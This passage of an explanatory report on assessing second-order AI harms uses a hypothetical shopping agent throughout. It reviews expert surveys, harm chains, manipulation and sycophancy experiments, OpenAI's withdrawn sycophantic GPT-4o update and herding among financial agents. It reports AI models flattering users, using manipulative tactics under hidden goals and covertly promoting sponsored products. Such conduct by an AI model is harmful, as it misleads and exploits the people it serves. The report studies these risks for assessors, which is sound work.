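In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's ratings and reasons and can change their own. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to whoever has the highest status.

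In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. MIT Sloan describes that period as near enough for grounded judgements and far enough to include risks that are only now emerging. The experts thought that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic safeguards, they thought five would still be above 10%, including inequality and unemployment, which is largely a second-order harm.

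These percentages measure expert opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn that two experts rating the same risk may have had different harms in mind. The rankings also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came 8th when experts picked their top concerns but 20th when they rated severity.

A study like this helps a government set priorities. It is less useful for judging a single product, because "inequality and unemployment" doesn't specify how the harm would occur. The shopping agent's assessors would learn much more from a small Delphi in which 20 retail economists estimate the probability of each link in one harm chain.

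Experts also tend to overlook things that are obvious to the people who would live with the system. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) therefore asked 52 news consumers, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers in the European Union to each write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could damage the news. Each story had to take place five years ahead and have a main character from the writer's own group. The researchers removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed signs of AI writing or haste, then sorted the harms in the remaining 119.

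All three groups wrote about job losses and inaccurate news. Only consumers described mental harm or feeling disoriented by conflicting sources, and only developers raised freedom of expression. With about 40 stories per group, some of these differences may be due to chance. Most of the writers were white and well educated, and the average age in each group was between 30 and 35, so the study probably missed harms that older or poorer people would have noticed.

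A story can show how a harm might happen but not how likely it is. It can also reveal benefits. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 Americans wrote about good or bad effects of personal chatbots and explained why those effects mattered to them. *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) provides a guidebook for using this method in risk assessments. The shopping agent's assessors should recruit small sellers and people who would never install the agent, as well as future users.

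### Suggestion tools and catalogues

Several research tools show developers possible harms while they are still designing a product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two earlier tools. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of harm for each group a system might affect, and Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble what a developer is building. The paper's own tool, also called RiskLens, compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents, ranks the most relevant ones and drafts an account of how something similar could happen again.

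Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens with 21 people familiar with AI, who considered a wider range of risks and used more evidence to justify their judgements. The participants also pointed out omissions, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, so the researchers added 13 features. In a separate test, the original tool's recommendations beat a generic alternative in 86% of comparisons. But a language model did most of the judging, and another language model had supplied the relevance scores used in training. The result is therefore weak evidence that teams using RiskLens prevent more harm.

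Who uses these tools also matters. *Farsight* (2024) reports a test with 42 people, all recruited from one large American technology company. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) suggests that such tools may work best for developers who already care about responsible AI. A company may need to make using the tools compulsory to reach other developers.

Catalogues are a simpler aid. The MIT AI Risk Repository combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and groups most of these risks into 24 subdomains. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends such catalogues because they organise the subject and provide material for other methods. They are probably best used late, since people who start with a list may never look beyond it. After drawing their wheels and loops, assessors can write, for each of the 24 subdomains, either a harm chain or one sentence explaining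 why there is none.

Fröhling and colleagues used a shorter checklist with six headings: political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal. With it, they found that their models had suggested almost no environmental effects. Their definition of a systemic consequence, adapted from the European Union's code of practice for AI, can also serve as a checklist. It covers effects on international markets, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society at large. Any such list will need updating because, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form.

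### A harm chain for the shopping agent

Suppose the assessors have used several of these methods and repeatedly identify a possible harm to the sellers. They write this concern as a chain of four links. Because the agent is hypothetical, the evidence column contains only what someone could reasonably argue before release.

| Link | Who acts | Evidence before release | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
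| 1. Sellers adapt to the agent | Sellers | Fairly good, by analogy: sellers already write listings to suit search engines | Change only the wording of a listing and see whether the agent buys more |
| 2. Variety falls | Sellers and manufacturers | Weak: the agent might instead find obscure products that shoppers miss | Count the products that make up 80% of sales in a category |
| 3. Small sellers leave | Small sellers | Weak: it depends on how much adapting costs them | Track closures among sellers with sales under $1 million, and interview the owners |
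| 4. Users lose the means to compare | Users and review sites | Moderate: people who stop comparing get out of practice, and review sites lose visitors | Ask a random sample of users to buy ten items without the agent, and compare what they pay with what non-users pay |

Parts of a chain written this way can be proved wrong. If the agent buys the same products however sellers word their listings, one common way of adapting won't work. If the number of products that make up 80% of sales holds steady for a year after sellers have adapted, the second link looks doubtful.

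The table also helps readers avoid the common mistake of judging a whole chain likely because each link sounds likely. If each link had a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of only about 13%. The first three links still matter, because the closure of thousands of small shops would be a harm even if users could still compare prices.

Assessors can check the chain by working backwards. In the fishbone method, which *Risk assessment at AGI companies* also recommends, they start with the harm and repeatedly ask how it might occur. Starting from "users can't tell whether they are overpaying", they might notice that the agent could cause this harm in fewer steps, by no longer showing users the options it rejected. This could happen without any action by sellers, and the company could discover it by reading its own designs.

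### Ranking the chains and deciding when to stop

Government Communications ranked its risks by likelihood and severity. For second-order harms, reversibility is worth judging separately, because a moderate harm that lasts for decades can matter more than a serious one that is over in a month. Multiplying rough scores for likelihood, severity and reversibility would hide this. It is better to check plausibility first, setting aside any causal chain with a link that nobody can support, and then order the rest by how many people they would affect and how long recovery would take.

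For the shopping agent, a run on several banks would rank first because it could be enormous and happen within hours. Assessors would examine it with financial stress tests. The chain about sellers would rank second. It would develop over months, which leaves time to notice it, but closed shops rarely reopen. Users forgetting how to budget might rank third, since most could relearn. Assessors would need persuasion experiments before they could rank any chain that begins with the agent talking people into purchases.

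The search for harms has to end at some point. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, the number of new risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs. Levelling off is a sensible reason to stop using a particular method, but it doesn't mean the list is complete, because the specialists still found 19 risks that 30 runs had missed. A better rule is to stop when a different method, used with a different group of people, produces no new chain that would change the decision. Delaying release by a month to find another 50 minor chains isn't worthwhile if the company would release the agent on the same terms anyway.

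### Monitoring after release

Some links can't be tested until people are using the system. The most familiar evidence at that stage comes from incident databases such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, public records in which volunteers and researchers collect reports of AI failures. Tang and colleagues gathered 346 incidents from AIAAIC for the 18 months to October 2024, and another 1,688 for the next 20 months. The monthly rate rose from about 19 to about 84, but nobody can tell from these counts how much of the rise came from more harm and how much from wider use or more thorough reporting.

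AI incident databases mostly miss second-order harms because an incident needs an identifiable event. A shop that closes after two slow years won't appear in them. Online discussion may give an earlier hint. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) presents a method for sorting harms described on Reddit, but recommends treating the result as a scouting tool because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. For the shopping agent, a forum for small traders would be a better place to look.

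Usage logs show what people do with a system. When the Assist team read its samples of anonymised prompts, it found many early users summarising documents and drafting communications plans, so it could check whether the tool did those tasks well. Removing names isn't always enough to protect people, because the text of a prompt can identify its author. A safer approach is to publish only totals for large groups and add a little random error to each. The shopping agent's company could report every month what share of purchases went to small sellers, and never release a figure based on fewer than 1,000 users. A fall from 30% to 22% in six months would be a warning. But the company couldn't tell from the logs why the share fell, and the logs contain nothing about people who don't use the agent.

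A comparison group helps show whether the system caused a change. Government Communications recommends regularly comparing decisions made with AI to decisions made by people alone, which could reveal bias in a hiring tool. But comparing people who have the system with people who don't fails for many second-order harms, because the harm reaches both groups. Suppose the company gives the agent to a random half of a city's residents, and sellers respond by raising prices for everyone. Both halves would pay the same higher prices, so the company would see no difference between them and conclude that the agent was harmless.

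The company should therefore compare whole markets. Suppose it releases the agent in some regions but not in similar ones, and each group starts with 10,000 small sellers. A year later, 8,800 remain in the first group and 9,500 in the second. Small sellers were closing anyway, but 700 more closed where the agent was available, which is a reasonable first estimate of its effect. If many sellers trade nationally, the agent will also have hurt sellers in the comparison regions, and the true effect will be larger. In that case, the company could instead release the agent for some product categories and not others.

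Someone also has to review the results. The Assist team gave each member one risk category to watch and met for 45 minutes every fortnight. It moved risks down the list when they didn't happen and added new ones as they appeared.

### How a failed search looks

A poor search for harms can still produce a long and impressive document. One sign of a poor search is that every harm on the list is already familiar from the news, such as bias, privacy breaches and false information. Assessors can check the list by replacing the product's name with that of a different AI product. If the list still makes sense, they have described AI in general. One specialist in the study by Fröhling and colleagues dismissed data breaches for this reason, saying they come with "anything with AI".

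Another sign is that nobody who could be harmed took part in the assessment. This is easy to miss when the assessors have consulted plenty of users, because second-order harms often affect people who don't use the system. For the shopping agent, participants should include at least a few small sellers, and the final document should record what changed because of their input.

The last sign is a chain in which no link could be shown to be false. For example, no measurement could count against the claim that "the agent will erode trust in commerce." A testable prediction would be that "within a year, at least 5% more small sellers will close in regions with the agent than in similar regions without it." A company or regulator can decide in advance what to do if that prediction turns out to be right.

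## Testing for manipulation

To judge whether the shopping agent could talk people into purchases, assessors need to know how strongly AI systems influence what people believe and do. Researchers have run large experiments on this since late 2024, but most measure persuasion in general, and only a few try to isolate manipulation.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and flattery

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

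Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a broad form of it, in which the model endorses users' actions, views or self-image. A test for hidden agendas can miss sycophancy, because a sycophantic model needn't be steering anyone towards a goal.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two harms. An attempt to manipulate someone is a harm in itself, because it fails to respect their judgement. The attempt does further harm if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Testers therefore need to know how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often people change their minds or behaviour as a result.

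| Type of experiment | What the researchers measure | Does it isolate manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Political conversations | Agreement with a policy or support for a candidate | No, honest and misleading arguments both count |
| Google DeepMind's studies | Manipulative tactics, and changes in belief and behaviour | Only the count of tactics does |
| Shopping with a chatbot | Choice of sponsored products, and whether shoppers notice | Partly, because the chatbot's motive is hidden in most conditions |
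| Advice on personal conflicts | Endorsement of users' actions, and its effect on them | No, it tests flattery |
| Month-long chatbot use | Attachment, loneliness and wellbeing | No, it tests reliance |

### What makes chatbots persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the AI versions moved participants' ratings by an average of 9.4 points, which doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

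Of the arguing styles the researchers tested, using facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Models told to argue this way moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Training mattered more than tailoring. Open models moved people 7.3 points on their own, and 2.3 points more when a second model, built to predict which reply would be most persuasive, chose from at least 12 possible replies.

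The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. A test only for deliberate deception could therefore miss a model that misleads people because it makes many claims and gets some of them wrong.

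In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI chatbots can persuade voters. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts were roughly four times the measured effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The effect in Canada was almost three times as large as in the United States. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to a real campaign, because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn in their *Nature* commentary,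 *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the chatbots gave less reliable facts when supporting right-wing positions.

By 2026, AI could beat expert human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can supply. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

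### How long the effects last and whether people act

Most of the effect on attitudes fades. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

Changing someone's attitude is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. Their two experiments involved 14,779 people in total, and in the second, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures.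 For example, telling the AI to give people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Assessors of the shopping agent should therefore measure what people buy rather than ask what they think of a product.

Signing a petition is easy, though, and the participants were paid to take part. The result doesn't show that a chatbot could get people to make a large or difficult change in their lives.

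### Testing for manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as persuading someone to put more of an imaginary $1,000 into a risky fund. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

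The researchers then had a language model check the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. A model with a hidden goal may therefore manipulate people without being told to, although an automated judge can misclassify a legitimate warning as an appeal to fear.

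More manipulation didn't reliably produce more influence. On public policy, the versions with and without manipulative instructions changed people's beliefs about equally. In finance, both versions persuaded more people than the cards did to commit a small bonus to their chosen investment. In health, the version without those instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

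A company can't infer how much harm its model does from how often the model uses suspicious phrases. If a test finds no manipulation in health advice in Britain, the company shouldn't assume the same holds for investment advice in India. For the shopping agent, the company would need to test purchases and savings separately in each country where it plans a large release.

### Flattery and emotional reliance

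Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models on average sided with the writer 51% of the time.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many people actually failed to apologise. Still, it suggests a second-order harm, because the other person in the conflict may miss out on an apology without having used the model.

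Emotional reliance takes longer to test. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model so that some people got a warm, friendly version and others a cold, formal one. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4. People who used the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their emotional and social health was no better. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A company that tested only first impressions would probably choose the warm version.

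*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 ChatGPT users. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. This is weaker evidence that chatbots cause harm, because the researchers asked for at least five minutes of use a day but didn't control how much longer people stayed. People who were already getting lonelier may have chosen to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

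### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week later, the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

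The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward signal in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers who tried the model hands-on didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, though some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

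OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update when its measurements were favourable. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, but later described the launch as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

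The testers' unease was a precautionary signal, and OpenAI overruled it with evidence that had little relevance to the problem. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of whether users like it. In terms of the threshold model, the A/B test could barely distinguish a harmful update from a harmless one, so its good result should hardly have lowered anyone's estimate of the danger.

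The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, their unease is weak evidence, and OpenAI didn't say in its account how often that happens. But even weak evidence can justify a short delay. OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong and spent a few days testing for it while users kept a version that already worked.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI had this written standard but no test of whether the update met it.

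OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good. This is close to the weak form of the precautionary principle.

### From a laboratory effect to a social harm

A laboratory result alone doesn't show how much a system will change society. Evaluators can make a rough estimate by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the share of people who have such a conversation and the share of the effect that remains when they act. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves people 10 points, 5% of voters talk to it, and 15% of the effect remains on election day. The average shift across all voters is 0.075 points. A rival campaign's chatbot might cancel part of that shift.

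Exposure is often the hardest part to achieve. In the contest with human experts, participants were paid and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Most people wouldn't choose to spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are.

The estimate changes if the persuader is an assistant people already use. Suppose 60% of voters consult the same assistant, and it keeps nudging them until election day. If repetition maintained the full 10-point effect, the average shift would be 6 points, 80 times the earlier estimate. Nobody has shown that repetition works that well, but even a tenth of that shift could matter in a close election.

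Who controls the assistant therefore matters as much as how persuasive it is. If rival campaigns have equally good chatbots, their efforts may largely cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying both campaigns could still give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Assessors should ask who can change a system's goals and whether outsiders would notice.

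### A two-point shift in what the shopping agent buys

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the closest evidence for the shopping agent. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

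| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

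Each participant was scored on the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The detection score is the average of these scores. Labels helped people recognise the promotion, but the small fall in sponsored choices could have been due to chance.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by only 1.2 points among those who had used the search engine. Most people stood by their choice, so much of this influence may have done them little harm. The test is still useful, because people who abandon a choice once they learn about a hidden motive probably hadn't reasoned their way to it.

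Suppose the shopping agent shifts only 2% of its users' spending towards products that pay the company a commission. On purchases of $40 billion a year, that redirects $800 million. Users still receive goods for this money, so they lose only part of it. If the promoted goods are worth 10% less to them than what they would otherwise have bought, they lose $80 million a year, or $8 each. The 2% and 10% are invented, and the table shows how the loss changes with each.

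| Shift in spending | Amount redirected | Loss if goods are 2% worse | 10% worse | 30% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $200 million | $4 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| 2 points | $800 million | $16 million | $80 million | $240 million |
| 10 points | $4 billion | $80 million | $400 million | $1.2 billion |

Exposure is well known, because every purchase goes through the agent. Decay matters little, because the agent influences people at the moment they buy. The weakest input is probably how much worse the promoted goods are, since the book experiment didn't measure that. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because people are easily talked into a free book, but those who reorder the same detergent every month may ignore the agent's suggestions.

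Sellers could lose more than users. If small sellers made 30% of the agent's sales, or $12 billion, and lost the whole $800 million, their income from those sales would fall by almost 7%. Their share of sales would fall only from 30% to 28%, a change that someone reading monthly usage logs could easily dismiss.

The company could measure the shift in a small trial by randomly choosing which products to promote, as Salvi and colleagues did. To detect a rise from 20% to 22% reliably, it would need about 6,500 purchases with promotion and 6,500 without. The book experiment had only about 400 people in each condition, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. A trial with 1,000 users, each making 100 purchases a year, would produce enough data in about seven weeks, or somewhat longer because one person's purchases tend to resemble each other. A small trial would work well for this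 harm, though it would reveal little about bank runs.

Testing for manipulation should include purchases the agent makes without asking. An agent that orders a sponsored detergent hasn't persuaded anyone, so a test based on conversations would find no manipulation. The company would have to compare what the agent bought with what its users had asked for.

### How the rules define harmful manipulation

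Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI practices that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only if a practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". Regulators can act before the harm occurs, but they have to show that it is likely and serious. A loss of $8 a year would hardly count as significant for one user. The article also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could try to rely on the $80 million total or on the damage to small sellers.

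The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies earlier in a product's life. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it must assess their most capable models for systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, before release. They can't wait for evidence that anyone has been harmed. However, this duty falls on the company that makes the model, and the shopping agent's maker may be renting a model from another company.

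Akbulut and colleagues think that both texts define manipulation too much by its results. Before release, a developer can observe what a model does far more reliably than it can predict what will happen to users. Harms too small to matter to one person, such as those the shopping agent could cause, may also add up to a large harm to society.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a harmful manipulation threshold of its own to the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026. The company kept it when it updated the *Frontier Safety Framework* that April,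 and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that the company was still assessing new models under the framework in October.

A capability threshold is precautionary because it lets the company act on what a model could do, before anyone has used it to do harm. This threshold has two weaknesses. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. The threshold is also about misuse, so it is better suited to a propagandist using a model than to a model that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery.

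In April 2025, shortly before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI by contrast removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It reserves the framework for the most severe dangers. The company planned to deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, investigations of misuse, and a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Critics such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni thought this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming.

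OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because the harm from persuasion usually builds gradually and a framework designed for sudden catastrophes may be poorly suited to managing it. But the alternative has to work, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that same month without a test for behaviour that its Model Spec already discouraged.

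## Assessing economic instability

The shopping agent could pass every test for manipulation and still do economic damage, for example if millions of copies make the same sensible decision at the same time. Discussions of AI and economic instability tend to conflate three mechanisms. Many systems may react alike and amplify a financial shock. Firms may replace workers faster than those workers can find new jobs, which leaves people with less to spend. Investors who have put large sums into AI companies may lose confidence and sell.

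Correlated behaviour and displacement result from using AI systems, so deployment decisions can make them better or worse. A collapse in AI shares depends on what investors expect and how much AI companies have borrowed. The economist Jon Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also list the two financial dangers, correlated behaviour and a collapse in AI shares, separately.

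### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). In December, 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip makers' shares had lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres, none of which depends on an AI system malfunctioning.

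Borrowing could make a reversal worse. In November the Bank of England estimated that the largest technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it, as when a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

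Bank of England staff had already examined a much larger fall in the July edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). In their scenario, American shares lose 45% over six quarters and companies everywhere pay more to borrow. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of the damage coming from higher borrowing costs and a little over a third from share prices. The Bank judged that British banks could cope because they had withstood comparable economic damage in its 2024 and 2025 stress tests. It reviewed the real swings in the November edition (2026) and found that spillovers between markets had been limited.

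None of this should count for or against releasing the shopping agent. Holding back dozens of products at once might disappoint investors, but supporting share prices is a poor reason to release a product. A boom is likely to reverse if AI earns less than expected, while displacement tends to be worst if AI works very well, so anyone who cites both in support of one restriction needs a separate argument for each.

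### How AI can amplify a financial shock

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) treat a crisis as the result of many institutions separately deciding whether to pull their money out or keep it invested. The right choice for each institution depends on what the others do.

The same logic applies to a saver deciding whether to leave money in a bank. Suppose that staying earns an extra $50 if the bank survives and loses $2,000 if it fails. Staying is worthwhile only while the probability of failure is below 50/2,050, or about 2.4%. But each withdrawal makes the bank more likely to fail, which gives everyone else more reason to withdraw. Deposit insurance works by shrinking the loss. If the saver would lose only the equivalent of $20 in delay and inconvenience, staying is worthwhile up to a failure probability of about 71%.

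Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI doesn't add a new weakness to this system. It acts on old ones, such as heavy borrowing, a shortage of cash and poor information about who owes what to whom. It does so in three ways:

- AI systems process information better than people, so fewer institutions stay put merely because they are unsure.
- Systems built on the same models and data reach the same conclusion, a condition that Danielsson and Uthemann call risk monoculture.
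- They act quickly, so a crisis that once took days could unfold in minutes or hours.

AI traders could make markets calmer on most days, because they would identify small shocks as minor and keep trading. But in a serious shock, they would all leave the market at once. A few quiet years are therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

The same abilities could also stop a panic, if agents recognise that a rumour is false and all stay. Danielsson and Uthemann think the outcome depends partly on the authorities, who will need their own AI systems, direct links to private firms' systems, and emergency lending that starts automatically when certain conditions are met. Automatic lending, however, gives banks less reason to be careful, because they can count on a rescue.

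### One trigger and 10 million agents

Suppose each of the 10 million shopping agents independently has a 3% chance of moving its user's $5,000 on a given day. On average, 300,000 agents would move a total of $1.5 billion a day. The number of agents would typically differ from that average by about 540 (the standard deviation, or the square root of 10,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), which banks would hardly notice.

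Now suppose that all the agents share one model and one trigger, which fires on 3% of days. The daily average is still $1.5 billion, but all the money moves on about 11 days a year, $50 billion on each.

Reality would be somewhere in between. If every pair of agents has the same correlation, ρ, the variance in the number that move is:

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of agents and p is the chance that any one of them moves.

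| How the agents decide | Average moved per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independently (ρ = 0) | $1.5 billion | $2.7 million |
| Slightly alike (ρ = 0.01) | $1.5 billion | $850 million |
| One model and one trigger (ρ = 1) | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion |

A correlation of 0.01 would look negligible in most research, but with 10 million agents it makes the daily swings over 300 times larger than if the agents acted independently. An assessor who measures only how often the agent moves money will miss this difference, because the rate is 3% in every row.

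For comparison, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew more than $40 billion on a single day in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure. The comparison is imperfect because the agents' $50 billion would be spread over many banks unless the trigger concerned one of them. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were also uninsured, whereas deposit insurance would normally cover a balance of $5,000, so a well-informed human saver would have little reason to panic. But an agent instructed to find the best interest rate may move insured money anyway, and the bank has to find the cash whatever the reason for the withdrawal.

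Even a trial with 1,000 users can show whether the agents act alike. If they act independently, about 30 will move money each day, give or take 5, but if they share a trigger, all 1,000 will move it on the same day. A trigger that fires on 3% of days has a 40% chance of not firing during a 30-day trial and a 6% chance of not firing during a 90-day one. A trigger that fires about once in three years would probably not fire in either, so the company should also test simulated copies of the agents with invented bad news. If it can, it should include rival agents built on the same underlying model, because simultaneous withdrawals strain a bank no matter which company's agents make them.

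### Evidence from simulations and central banks

The experimental evidence on whether AI agents herd is mixed. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat classic laboratory experiments in which investors see a private clue about an asset and also watch what others buy. The models relied on their own clues more than people did, which suggests that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But instructions that stressed maximising profit could lead the models to follow the crowd where doing so was profitable.

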